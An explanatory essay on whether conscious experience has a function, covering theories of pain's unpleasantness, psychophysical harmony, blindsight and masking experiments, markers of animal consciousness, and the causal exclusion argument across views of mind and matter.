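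For a burn, the process would start with the infant's nervous system, which evolved to treat heat damage as something to avoid. The damage would also produce a sensation that is at first neither good nor bad. After the damage and the sensation have occurred together, perhaps only once, the infant's brain would begin to interpret the sensation itself as bad. This interpretation would not be conscious, but it would change the whole experience, just as a face looks different once we recognise it.

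Zietsch's account explains why pain and pleasure match harm and benefit so well. Any sensation that regularly accompanied harm would have become unpleasant, whatever it was like to begin with. Sensations that accompany harms and benefits about equally often should have no fixed value, and Zietsch thinks this is true of nervous anticipation, which can be horrible before a speech and enjoyable before a date. Colours accompany nothing in particular and are mostly neutral. He also applies the idea to sounds. People can arrange notes from low to high by listening to them, but they cannot arrange colours by wavelength just by looking at them. He suggests that they learn the order of notes partly because big objects make low sounds, while wavelengths of light have no such connection with size.

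Zietsch argues that a sensation is separable from its unpleasantness. He asks readers to press a fingernail into their palm, which is hardly unpleasant, and then to imagine the same sensation in an eyeball for no apparent reason. He also cites people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but do not mind it. Mørch interprets this condition differently, and the evidence fits either account. She thinks that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, that both are felt, and that people with the condition have lost the unpleasant part.

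The two accounts make different predictions about someone like Maya. If pain is bad because of how it feels, her first pain should be awful immediately. If she has to learn that it is bad, a first pain without any injury should be strange but not unpleasant. This test would be hard to run on newborns, because they may have learned some of this before birth.

Zietsch's explanation also has a gap. He says that when we call a sensation unpleasant, we mean that the brain interprets it as bad. If this interpretation is just a tendency to avoid the sensation, he has defined unpleasantness by its role, which is close to the kind of functionalism he sets aside. If unpleasantness is a further feeling that comes with the interpretation, we can still ask why the interpretation feels horrible and not delightful. Cutter and Crummett raise the same difficulty for philosophers who think pain is bad because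 it causes a feeling of dislike. Those philosophers still have to explain why felt dislike goes with avoidance.

If Zietsch is right, unpleasantness is not an adaptation for avoiding harm. He argues that an animal must recognise a burn as harmful before it can learn to dislike the sensation, so it learns nothing new from the pain. He still thinks sensations have effects, because what we learn about them changes how we behave, and he concludes that his account is incompatible with epiphenomenalism. But an epiphenomenalist could adapt the account by saying that the brain learns about the neural state that causes the sensation. Zietsch describes the learning in terms of brain states when he explains how it would work on a physicalist view.

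### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers now treat the match between pain and avoidance as one example of psychophysical harmony, the fact that experiences fit with behaviour and with one another in ways that seem lucky. Cutter and Crummett give several other examples, such as that someone reaching for a ball usually has an experience of something round, which gives her a reason to believe that a ball is there. Kent points out that the laws of physics do not rule out a person fleeing skilfully from a tiger while aware only of the subatomic particles in her kneecaps.

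Our descriptions of experience also tend to be true. For example, people correctly say that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green. To show why this is puzzling, Cutter and Crummett compare two machines. One always crunches before it prints "HIGH", and the other always plays a high note before it prints "HIGH". A shared mechanism could explain why the word and the sound go together in each machine, but not why the second machine's words describe its sounds. Influence of the sounds on the printing would not be enough to explain this either, because louder sounds might have produced longer words. For the same reason, they do not think interactionism explains harmony just by giving experiences some influence on the brain.

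Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is strong evidence for God. A good creator would have reason to choose laws that let creatures act sensibly and understand their own experiences, while an undesigned universe could have had any laws. They illustrate the strength of this evidence with invented numbers. If harmony is 50 times as likely with God as without, someone who started out thinking atheism ten times as likely as theism should end up thinking theism five times as likely as atheism.

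The result depends heavily on the figure of 50. In the example with six pairings, the actual pairing could be at most six times as likely with a designer as without one, and the same person would still favor atheism by ten to six. Cutter and Crummett need many separate coincidences to get a much larger figure, so their argument is weaker if a few simple laws account for most of them.

The philosopher Adam Pautz considers harmony a serious unsolved problem, but objects that God may be too improbable to begin with. He asks why we should not equally believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much of it there is, or one who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a perfectly good and knowledgeable creator is a simpler hypothesis than one with an arbitrary taste for cheese. Suffering is harder to dismiss because the laws that make pain a good reason to avoid injury also cause agony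 in animals that cannot escape, which a good creator would have had reason to prevent. Cutter and Crummett accept that suffering may count against God's existence, but think the evidence from harmony could outweigh it.

Functionalists can object that if pain is a functional state, not even God could have made it go with pursuit. Cutter and Crummett reply with an analogy. A visitor to an island is fairly sure that nobody could move its boulders, but finds them arranged in a neat circle. The visitor should conclude that somebody did move them, and Cutter and Crummett think harmony should likewise make people doubt functionalism. This is reasonable for someone who was unsure about functionalism, but someone with very good reasons to believe it could accept the harmony without concluding anything about a creator.

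Other explanations do not involve God. Bradford Saad has proposed a basic law by which experiences cause whatever physical response they best justify. Cutter and Crummett have no serious objection to this, but they say a universe with such a law would be aiming at something good, which most atheists deny. Mørch thinks that phenomenal powers explain the match between pain and avoidance without any purpose or designer. The existence of many universes with different laws would not explain the harmony we find, because most conscious creatures would then live with less of it than we do. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks a more basic question about why the laws connecting matter and mind apply to anything in our universe, so that there is experience at all.

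Even if the theistic explanation were right, it would not show that feelings have effects. A creator could have made pain accompany avoidance even if brain activity alone caused the avoidance. Cutter and Crummett first present their argument on the assumption that every movement has a sufficient physical cause. James had considered such an arrangement, a "pre-established harmony" between feelings and bodies, but set it aside because he expected Huxley's scientific supporters to reject it.

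## Evidence on what experience adds to behaviour

Laboratory experiments might settle whether experience affects behaviour, even if thought experiments about pain cannot. In the contrastive method, researchers compare how people do the same task when they are aware of something relevant to it and when they are not. If people do worse without awareness, the difference is a clue to what experience adds. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes how neuroscientists use the same comparison to look for brain activity that accompanies conscious perception.

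### How to tell whether someone is unaware

Some researchers study people who have lost one kind of awareness through brain damage. Others hide a stimulus from healthy volunteers, usually by showing a meaningless pattern immediately before and after it, a method called masking. Both depend mainly on what people say about their experience, and people can be too cautious to report something they only faintly experienced.

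If someone denies seeing a flash but correctly guesses which of two screens it appeared on, that doesn't prove she perceived it unconsciously. Suppose the flash produces a signal of strength 4 in her visual system, while an empty screen produces a signal of 1. If she says she saw something only when the signal is above 7, she will deny seeing the flash, but she can still choose the correct screen by comparing 4 with 1. She may have had a weak experience that she didn't think worth reporting. Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion" in a published debate about unconscious perception.

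### Blindsight and the monkey Helen

Much of the evidence on blindsight comes from DB, the patient who was astonished to learn how often his guesses were right. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may have been the first experiments on the condition, by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues. They flashed a light in the blind part of DB's visual field and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he was much more accurate when he reached for the target with a finger, especially if the target was large. He could also tell horizontal lines from vertical ones well above chance.

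Nichols and Grantham recount Owen Flanagan's argument that awareness has a function. He pointed out that people with blindsight never start an action towards something in the blind area, however well they guess about it. Similarly, people with prosopagnosia, who do not consciously recognise familiar faces, don't rush to greet an old friend, even though their hearts beat faster. Flanagan thought the best explanation was that awareness helps people understand what is around them and act on it.

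People with blindsight may sometimes act on visual information they aren't aware of without being prompted. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, mentions a patient who walked around obstacles without anyone asking him to guess where they were.

A more serious objection is that people with blindsight may be partly aware. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient called GR. Their first two experiments gave the usual blindsight results, but the third suggested that GR had severely degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, studied SL, whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, and found that whether she seemed aware depended on how they measured awareness. *The nature of blindsight* reports that some patients do better when instructed to report being "aware" of a signal rather than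 "seeing" it.

Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that blindsight patients in general still see consciously, but in a degraded way. If he is right, blindsight doesn't show that people can do some things without experience. It would also be a poor guide to what experience adds, because the patients' problems could come from having too little visual information.

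Others think this goes too far. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* lists ways in which blindsight differs from weak normal vision. For instance, one patient performed better with certain stimuli on the blind side than on the normal side. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, concede that some patients keep some awareness of some stimuli, but say that in other cases awareness was clearly more impaired than the ability to tell stimuli apart. This weaker claim is enough to show a partial dissociation between awareness and performance, but it does not show that anyone performed well with no experience at all.

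Humphrey's monkey is harder to interpret because nobody could ask her what she saw. In *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* (1974), Humphrey reports on Helen, a rhesus monkey who had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex to surgery. Over the eight years he studied her, she regained useful but limited vision. She came to find her way around by sight much as other monkeys do, without prompting. But she could not recognise faces or food by sight, according to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*. If Helen had no visual experience, such experience is not necessary for finding one's way by sight, but it might be necessary for recognising things.

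### The burning house

People with unilateral neglect, which usually follows damage to one side of the brain, behave as though half of what is in front of them did not exist. In 1988 Marshall and Halligan showed a woman with neglect two pictures of a house. One had flames coming out of the left side, which she neglected. She said the houses were identical, but when the researchers asked which she would rather live in, she reliably chose the one that was not on fire.

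Nichols and Grantham use this study against the suggestion that experience is necessary for recognising things. The woman seems to have classified the flames as something bad without experiencing them. However, she was only one patient, and she might have vaguely experienced a difference that she could not describe. Her choice was also much simpler than most of what people do with objects they recognise. She only had to prefer one of two pictures, whereas someone who consciously saw the fire could also have explained the choice or wondered how the fire started.

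### Learning that one event predicts another

Researchers have also studied which kinds of learning require awareness. In classical conditioning, someone who repeatedly sees a light before feeling a puff of air in the eye begins to blink at the light. In delay conditioning, the light is still on when the puff arrives, whereas in trace conditioning the light goes off and the puff follows after a gap.

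Experiments seemed to show that some kinds of learning require consciousness and others don't. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) cites several studies in which simple classical conditioning worked without awareness. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* (Wiese, 2020) describes a proposal that relies partly on evidence that people need consciousness for trace conditioning, in which there is a gap between the two stimuli. If both findings held, experience might help the brain retain information about a stimulus that is no longer present.

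The division now looks much less clear. There are reports of trace conditioning in patients in a vegetative state, and there is also evidence that, without awareness, people sometimes fail to learn even when there is no long gap between the stimuli. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond gave volunteers one reaction-time task with visual stimuli and another with puffs of air to the eye, then mixed the tasks so that a particular visual stimulus predicted the puff. Many volunteers never noticed the connection, and they did not learn to blink at that stimulus. Telling people about the connection greatly increased both awareness and blinking.

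The unaware volunteers in this experiment could see the visual stimuli and feel the puffs, but they did not know that one predicted the other. The result is therefore evidence that such knowledge helps people learn, but it provides little evidence about what the experience of a light or a puff contributes.

### Learning what to do

In instrumental learning, people learn which actions bring rewards. In 2008, Pessiglione and colleagues reported that volunteers could learn to approach rewarding symbols and avoid punishing ones without consciously seeing either. The result was striking because the volunteers had to link a hidden symbol, an action and a later outcome.

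Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, found no such learning once they excluded conscious contributions. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (2020), the psychologist Lina Skora and her collaborators set out a plan to repeat the original design and, if the effect appeared, test it again with better methods. FORRT's replication database lists the replication as a failure in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

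The original task may have been too hard, because the reward came after the symbol had disappeared. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, therefore ran two experiments. The first used masked symbols and money. In the second, the hidden stimulus, the action and the reward overlapped in time, and the reward was something people want for its own sake instead of money. They found no unconscious learning in either experiment.

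Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) tested whether awareness is also necessary for using what one has already learned. They recruited 38 people, who saw two symbols, one at a time, and could press a key to approach the symbol or do nothing to avoid it. People won a token for each correct choice and lost one for each wrong choice. In one condition, they learned from 70 clearly visible presentations and then made 70 more choices with the same symbols masked. In the other, they saw a new pair of symbols, masked throughout.

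One symbol in each pair was symmetrical. To check awareness, the researchers asked after every masked trial whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether the person had any confidence in the answer. They discarded a trial if the answer was correct and the person had even a hunch about it. They also excluded the 12 people who were aware on more than a quarter of the masked trials.

They measured success with d′ ("d prime"), which compares how often someone approaches the rewarding symbol with how often they approach the punishing one. It is zero if someone approaches both equally often. For someone with no general tendency to press or not to press, a d′ of 2.9 means approaching the rewarding symbol about 93% of the time and the punishing one about 7%.

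| What people did | Average d′ |
|---|---|
| Learned with visible symbols | 2.90 |
| Tried to learn with masked symbols | 0.03 |
| Chose between masked symbols after learning with visible ones | −0.26 |
| Chose between masked symbols after trying to learn with masked ones | −0.05 |

Only the first score differed reliably from zero. People who had learned almost perfectly which symbol to approach could not use that knowledge when the symbol was masked.

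A related experiment measured heart rate, which normally drops more after an error than after a correct choice. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* reports this pattern on trials where people were aware of the symbol (24 people analysed). On unaware trials (27 people analysed), heart rate responded no differently to reward and punishment. So the body does not seem to have learned something that failed to show up in people's choices.

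Even habits may depend on awareness. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025), volunteers learned over 400 training trials to accept some symbols and reject others to collect valuable ice creams. The researchers then changed which ice creams were valuable. When the symbols were visible, the 75 people in the analysis made more mistakes if they had to go against their training, as expected of a habit. When the symbols were masked, they performed at chance and showed no bias towards the habitual response.

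A finding about arithmetic also failed to replicate. In 2012 Ric and Muller reported that people could follow a hidden instruction either to add two hidden digits or just to register them. *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules*, by Tal and Mudrik (2024), describes two experiments that had enough participants to detect such an effect but did not find it.

Hidden stimuli can still affect behaviour in simpler ways. Skora, Scott and Jocham cite experiments in which a masked stop signal slowed people's responses or made them abandon an action. They suggest that a hidden signal may be able to interrupt an action a person is about to take, but not to select between two actions. Together, these experiments make it unlikely that people can readily use masked symbols to learn or choose what to do, but it is less clear that this is because they don't consciously experience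 the symbols.

### What else disappears with awareness

Block objects that Flanagan and others who argue this way conflate experience with access. Someone with blindsight who is thirsty will not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of their visual field. This could be because they have no visual experience of the glass, or because they lack access to the visual information about it.

The masking experiments have the same limitation. Skora and her collaborators counted people as aware if they could correctly and confidently say whether a symbol was symmetrical. Being able to report this is a form of access. The experiments therefore compare trials with and without access, and they are evidence about experience only if access and experience occur together.

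To separate the effects of visual experience from those of access to visual information, researchers would need someone who had the access without the experience. Block imagined a person with "superblindsight", who learns to use information from the blind area without prompting. He suggested that Helen might be a real case, and Humphrey agreed. If so, what Helen could not do would be good evidence of what experience adds. But her inability to recognise food might mean only that her access was incomplete, and nobody knows whether she had visual experience.

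Alternatively, a common cause may remove both experience and the ability. A power cut stops a building's lights and its lift, but the lights don't make the lift move. Masking may likewise weaken a symbol's signal so much that it produces neither an experience nor a useful choice. Skora, Scott and Jocham similarly propose that masked symbols may not reach, or may not activate, the brain areas that store their value.

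The experiment on habits makes this explanation more plausible. Masking also abolished well-trained habits, which many psychologists think run without awareness. Höhmann and colleagues conclude that awareness may be necessary even for habits. But if masking stops a signal from reaching the areas that control action, it would disrupt habits whether or not they normally involve experience.

The same difficulty applies to complex partial seizures, which limit some patients to routine behaviour. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini argued that a seizure may impair experience and planning separately, because its abnormal electrical activity can disturb several brain systems at once.

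Researchers could reduce this problem by equalising the basic visual information. For example, they could adjust the brightness of shapes until a person with blindsight identified them equally well on the blind and normal sides, and then test whether the person could do more with the shapes on the normal side. Any difference would be less likely to result from a weak signal, but it could still be due to access, because the person could think and talk freely only about the shapes on the normal side.

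### Necessary for a task

A task could require experience without its other requirements producing experience. Wiese shows this with the information generation hypothesis of Kanai and colleagues, according to which consciousness depends on the ability to store information in compressed form and later expand it into a detailed representation. For example, someone who has looked away from a table could use a compressed memory of it to work out where a cup is and how to reach it.

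Kanai and colleagues begin with tasks that seem to require consciousness, such as responding after a delay or carrying out a plan. These tasks all require information generation, so the researchers infer that it is necessary for the functions associated with consciousness. They also consider the stronger hypothesis that information generation is sufficient for consciousness. If that were true, even a variational autoencoder, a fairly simple program that compresses and reconstructs data, would be conscious.

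The premises support much less than this:

1. Anything that performs these tasks is conscious.
2. Anything that performs these tasks generates information.
3. Therefore anything that generates information is conscious.

It doesn't follow that everything that generates information is conscious, or that every conscious creature generates information. Driving legally requires both a licence and insurance, but people can have either without the other. Wiese thinks there are other reasons to believe that information generation is necessary for most kinds of experience, and recommends treating it as something that many theories have in common. He doubts that it is sufficient, partly because a few experiments seem to show that people can hold information in working memory unconsciously, although researchers dispute this.

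Even if people can choose between symbols only when they experience them, experience may be just one of many requirements for the choice, and possibly a minor one. Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, compare this with a car's starter motor. A car may be unable to reach 180 miles per hour without one, but its engine and body shape explain why it goes so fast.

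### Asking what experience does for each capacity

Shepherd and Bayne think researchers have concentrated too much on what people cannot do unconsciously. Researchers usually reason that if someone manages a task even once without conscious experience, that task is not a function of experience. Shepherd and Bayne reply that experience could make people faster or more accurate without being necessary. Seeing someone's face, for example, helps people judge that person's emotions, though they can often do so without seeing it.

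One proposal is to start with particular mental capacities, such as recognising faces or switching between tasks, and ask whether some aspect of consciousness makes each one possible, improves it, or interferes with it. For example, some psychologists have claimed, controversially, that conscious deliberation makes certain decisions worse.

There may be no single answer to what experience is for. Shepherd and Bayne point out that the same petrol has different effects in different vehicles, and experience could likewise do different things in different brains. Pain, vision and conscious thought may also contribute to behaviour in different ways. An experiment with masked symbols could therefore show that visual experience matters for choosing between the symbols without showing anything about the function of pain.

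Stein and Peelen showed people upright or upside-down faces for between 8 and 33 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Participants had to say whether they had seen a face, which side of the screen it was on and whether it was upright. At 8 milliseconds, they could not tell whether a face was upright, but they still detected and located upright faces more accurately than upside-down ones. This suggests that some unconscious process is sensitive to a face's orientation.

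Shepherd and Bayne find the longer presentations at least as interesting. The advantage of upright faces was greatest at intermediate durations and smaller again at 33 milliseconds. They suggest that conscious and unconscious processes may work together to find faces, and that experimenters could test this by changing how much information the faces contain.

This is a better question than whether experience is strictly necessary, since it would be surprising if anything as useful as finding a face depended on only one process. But it does not remove the older difficulties. A face that stays on the screen longer gives people more information and more access to it, as well as a clearer experience. Shepherd and Bayne acknowledge that their approach inherits the usual problems of detecting consciousness.

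Shepherd and Bayne also advise against starting with a theory of consciousness and deriving a function from it. Researchers disagree widely about which theory is right, and several theories contain little about function. They expect a finished theory of what consciousness is to agree with an account of what it does, but they think research on capacities should come first.

### The limits of comparing species

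Experiments on humans can show only what experience does for humans now. To find out whether it helped other animals survive, biologists would ideally compare closely related species, some with experience and some without. They could also look for experience in distantly related species with similar ways of life. If it had evolved separately in several lineages that faced the same problem, that would be good evidence that it helped solve the problem.

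Both comparisons require a way to tell which species have experience, and none of the tests used with people transfers easily. Animals cannot say whether they saw a masked symbol, and brain activity is not a simple substitute for such a report. Some theorists link conscious access to activity in frontal brain areas, but Cabral-Calderin and her colleagues note that this activity decreases in experiments where people do not have to report what they experience. It may therefore reflect reporting an experience more than having one.

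Mikhalevich describes a circular problem. If biologists knew what experience was for, they could look for it in species that had faced the same evolutionary pressures. But to find out what it is for, they need to compare species with and without it, which already requires reliable signs of experience.

One way to study animal consciousness is to adopt a theory of consciousness and apply it to animals. Mikhalevich, following Jonathan Birch, calls this a "theory-heavy" approach and warns that the choice of theory may settle the answer in advance. A theory that ties consciousness to language or to the mammalian cortex excludes most animals by definition, while integrated information theory can include them before anyone has gathered evidence.

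Researchers can instead look for a sign of experience without choosing a theory, as Ginsburg and Jablonka do with unlimited associative learning. But Mikhalevich objects that without some theory we have little reason to trust the sign.

### Markers that researchers can revise

Birch's "theory-light" approach lies between the two. He assumes that certain abilities and brain features probably contribute to experience, without assuming a complete theory of consciousness. Researchers look for several of these markers in an animal and revise the list as they learn more. The experiments on people could help them choose the markers. If humans can learn what to do only when they are aware of the relevant stimuli, an animal that learns in the same way is a somewhat better candidate for experience than one that does not.

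Kristin Andrews proposes a "dynamic marker approach", which starts with whatever leads people to regard familiar animals, such as dogs, as conscious. Researchers then study those animals to find further markers of consciousness, which they can look for in less familiar animals. Andrews hopes that the evidence will eventually support a theory, and that the theory will improve the markers.

The history of measuring temperature gives some reason for optimism about the study of consciousness. At first, people could check thermometers only against their own sense of hot and cold, but eventually they became good enough to correct that sense. Anil Seth thinks research on consciousness can progress in a similar way. He and Tim Bayne also recommend developing competing theories side by side and testing them severely, so that only the most plausible remain.

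Agreement between thermometers made with different liquids was evidence that they measured the same thing. Markers of experience can also agree with one another, but they might agree because they all detect access. Cabral-Calderin and her colleagues deal with this by assuming that access builds on experience, so that signs of access in an animal are also signs of experience. That is a reasonable working hypothesis, but it cannot also be a finding of the research that depends on it.

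Researchers who use markers to discover what experience is for also risk circular reasoning. Hermit crabs, for example, trade off avoiding electric shocks against keeping a good shell. If researchers treat such trade-offs as a marker of experience, every species they classify as conscious by this marker will be able to make them, but this will not show whether experience helps animals to do so. To test that, researchers would have to identify experience by other markers and then check whether species that have it make better trade-offs than similar species without it.

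Researchers would also need some species that they could confidently classify as lacking experience. Cabral-Calderin and her colleagues follow Andrews in assuming from the start that many animals have some form of experience. This assumption may protect animals from neglect and encourage researchers to study them, but it makes it harder to compare species with and without experience, because an animal that shows no known marker might still have a kind of experience that nobody has learned to detect.

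## What each view of mind and matter implies about function

Biologists might find reliable markers of experience and discover that animals with it protect their injuries better than similar animals without it. Even then, the brain processes that accompany experience could cause the whole difference. Some philosophers think they must, because of a general argument about causes. Philosophers with different views of how mind relates to matter answer this argument differently, and so disagree about whether experience could have a function.

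### The causal exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim did more than anyone to develop the argument. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes his central question: if every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause also possible?" Applied to experience and extended to natural selection, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
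3. Experience is distinct from the physical causes of behaviour.
4. Therefore experience does not regularly cause behaviour.
5. Natural selection cannot favour a property that has no effects on behaviour or the body.
6. Therefore natural selection did not favour experience.

The first premise is causal closure. Suppose someone burns a hand and then holds it under the cold tap. The arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and so on back to the nociceptors in the skin. If closure is true, an observer could trace all these causes without mentioning anything non-physical.

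Closure is a claim about how the world happens to be, not a truth of logic. One of the main arguments for it, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), is that physicists have found the causes of many kinds of event without ever needing a purely mental one, so they probably won't need one to explain the rest.

Closure alone does not stop experience from having effects, since an event can have two sufficient causes. When a firing squad shoots a prisoner, several of the bullets may each be enough to kill. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every deliberate movement anyone made had two independent sufficient causes. Robb's *Identity Theory* uses a stronger version of closure, on which only physical properties can produce physical effects. This version does not need the premise about double causes, but the success of physics supports it less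 directly.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini add in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that experience would be superfluous even if it and brain activity both caused the same behavior. If the brain activity is enough to move the hand, the hand will move with or without the pain. An animal without the experience would behave the same way and leave just as many offspring.

De Weerd and Dung point out that anyone who assumes experience has an evolutionary function also assumes it has a causal role, which is hard to deny. *The function(s) of consciousness revisited* goes further and claims that consciousness cannot be epiphenomenal if evolution is to explain its existence. That is too strong, because evolution can also explain by-products.

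| View | Response to the argument | Could selection have favoured experience? | Assumption behind this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Experience is not distinct from its physical causes | Yes, if it favoured the brain state | Each kind of experience is a kind of brain state |
| Functionalism | Experience is a causal role that brain states play | Yes, if playing the role was beneficial | There is nothing more to experience than the role |
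| Non-reductive physicalism | An experience and the brain state that constitutes it are not separate causes | Yes | The experience shares in the effects of the brain state |
| Epiphenomenalism | Accepts the conclusion | No | Experience is non-physical and closure is true |
| Interactionism | Rejects closure | Yes | Some physical events lack a sufficient physical cause |
| Panpsychism and Russellian monism | Experience, or what it is made of, is the inner nature of physical causes | It favoured the organisation of experience, but not the inner nature of matter | This inner nature contributes to what matter does |
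| Illusionism | There is no experience in the philosophers' sense | It may have favoured the appearance of experience | The appearance is a brain process |

### Gutfreund's version of the problem

In *The Mind-Evolution Problem* (2018), the neuroscientist Yoram Gutfreund reaches much the same difficulty from biology. Natural selection depends on what animals do, and neuroscientists can model the circuits behind behaviour without mentioning conscious states. Gutfreund asks how an animal's feelings can also cause its behaviour if unconscious circuits fully cause it.

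Gutfreund considers two ways experience might be useful. It might be a tool, as wings are a tool for flight, perhaps for making flexible decisions. Or it might be more like flight itself, an ability that brains evolved to provide because it is an advantage. An antelope escaping from a lion needs to run fast, but he finds nothing in evolutionary theory to explain why it must also feel terrified. On either proposal, experience would have to affect behaviour that neural circuits already fully cause.

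Treating experience as a by-product avoids this problem. Gutfreund puts the theory of unlimited associative learning in this category because Bronfman and colleagues did not give consciousness a function of its own. He complains that one could delete consciousness from their model without changing how the rest works. He concludes that researchers cannot explain how experience evolved until they have solved the hard problem, and that strong claims based on the evolution of cognition are for now "premature and unfalsifiable".

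### Experience as a brain state

Gutfreund's question assumes that feelings are something other than the activity of the circuits. According to the identity theory, each kind of experience is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. The burnt person's behaviour then has only one cause, and pain has whatever function the brain state has. If the state spread because it made animals protect their injuries, then pain spread for the same reason.

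Gutfreund thinks this answer detaches consciousness from evolutionary theory. He argues that only actions and the neural processes behind them affect selection, so it is irrelevant whether we can also describe some of those processes as experiences. But if pain is a neural process, selection for that process was selection for pain, however biologists describe it, just as a plant that evolved deep roots to reach water evolved them to reach H₂O.

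He is right that the identity adds nothing to the evolutionary explanation. Biologists could explain why animals have the process, but not why it hurts. *The Evolutionary Function of Consciousness and Fregean Representationalism* (Turzynski, 2017) quotes Flanagan and Polger on the related point that evolutionary explanations are for contingent features of organisms. If the process could not have occurred without hurting, biologists don't need an evolutionary explanation of why the two go together.

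The identity theory, which says that an experience is a brain state, also doesn't guarantee that experience has a function. Robinson and colleagues note that the brain state could itself be a by-product, like the blind spot in the eye.

Octopus brains are so unlike ours that octopuses may never be in the same kind of brain state as a person in pain. Some identity theorists accept that human pain and octopus pain are two different properties with one name. If so, they might have different functions, and biologists would have to study them separately. Robb instead identifies each instance of pain with a particular physical property, and lets these instances belong to one general type. Critics reply that an instance might then have its effects only because it is physical, not because it is a pain.

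The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup argues in IAI's *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved* that if materialism is true, experience cannot have a function. Physicists describe matter by quantities such as mass and charge, and in their models only quantities produce effects. Experiences are qualities, and knowing the frequency of red light would not tell a blind person what red looks like. An identity theorist can answer that the quantities and the experience belong to the same brain state, which we know about in two ways. Kastrup's argument works only if a physical state cannot have qualities that its physical description leaves out.

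### Experience as a functional role

On a simple version of functionalism, to be in pain is to be in a state that injury causes and that leads to moaning, attempts to repair the damage and the belief that one is in pain. In a summary on his page *Manuscripts and Conference Papers*, Thomas Polger stresses that functionalists think having a certain function is all there is to being in a certain mental state, not just that mental states have functions.

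If functionalists are right about experience, asking what pain does may be as trivial as asking what a tin opener does. Discovering exactly which role pain plays could still take a great deal of research, and knowing that role would leave open whether selection favoured it. Moaning, for example, might have benefited our ancestors by attracting help or harmed them by attracting predators. Functionalism is therefore compatible with the by-product view, except in versions that define the role by its adaptive value.

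Robinson and colleagues also derive the by-product view from an intuition that functionalism often prompts:

1. An unconscious organism with the same functional organisation could have performed any biological function that a conscious organism performs.
2. Selection cannot favour properties that make no difference to biological function.
3. Therefore experience is a by-product or an accident.

The conclusion does not follow. Bats fly without feathers, but feathers still help birds fly. Functionalists about experience should also reject the opening premise, because they hold that an organism with the same functional organisation would be conscious.

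Functionalists have a different problem with causes. If pain is by definition the state that causes avoidance, then "pain causes avoidance" means only that whatever causes avoidance causes avoidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to "the cause of the fire caused the fire", which is uninformative but true. We can usually identify the cause of a fire in another way, perhaps as a lit match. Functionalists can similarly identify pain with the brain state that plays the role, but this turns their view into a kind of identity theory.

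### The best answer for non-reductive physicalists

Many physicalists want to avoid that identity because different brain states could amount to pain in different animals. Non-reductive physicalists hold that a brain state wholly constitutes, or "realises", each pain, but that being in pain is a different property from being in that brain state.

Robinson and colleagues argue that the exclusion argument works against this view too. The neurons that realise a pain are enough to move a burnt hand under the tap, which leaves nothing for the pain itself to cause. Selection therefore could not have favoured the pain, so it must be a by-product or an accident.

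If this argument worked, it would show that many properties besides experience have no effects. Bird, bat and insect wings are made of different materials, so being a wing is not the same property as having any particular arrangement of molecules. The molecules in a swallow's wing are enough to produce lift, so by the same reasoning, being a wing has no effects and selection cannot favour wings. That conclusion is absurd. Some philosophers do question the causal powers of biological properties, however, and Kim thought that examples like this leave us to explain how such properties can have effects.

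The best explanation of how an experience and the brain state that realises it can both cause the same effect is that the experience's causal powers are included in those of the brain state. If a man steps on your toe, he and his foot both hurt you, but they are not rival causes, because the foot is part of the man. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's subset view applies a similar idea to properties.

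Suppose one person's brain state can make her protect a burnt hand, make her say that it hurts, and produce a certain pattern on a brain scan. Another person's brain state can do the first two but produces a different pattern. Being in pain has only the powers both states share. When either state makes someone protect the hand, the pain also makes them protect it, but the two aren't separate causes.

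This answer fits natural selection well. The brain states behind pain must have varied slightly between our ancestors, and those differences might explain the exact path each one's arm took. But survival depended on protecting the injury, which they all did. The shared property of being in pain explains why they did so better than any one pattern of neurons does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Shapiro and Sober's argument that it makes no sense to ask what experience adds to the brain state that realises it. Biologists can test whether the length of a mouse's tail affects its offspring's tails by cutting the parent's tail without changing its genes. But if a brain state realises a pain, nobody could remove the pain without changing the brain state.

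Kim objected that the subset view assumes mental properties have causal powers, which is the point in dispute. His objection is a bigger problem for pain than for beliefs, because it is fairly easy to see how having certain effects could amount to believing that it is raining, but nobody has shown why having certain effects should amount to hurting. If the hurt is something further that the brain state produces, the comparison with the man and his foot fails. The subset view therefore shows how experience could have a function if physicalism is true, but it gives dualists no reason to become physicalists.

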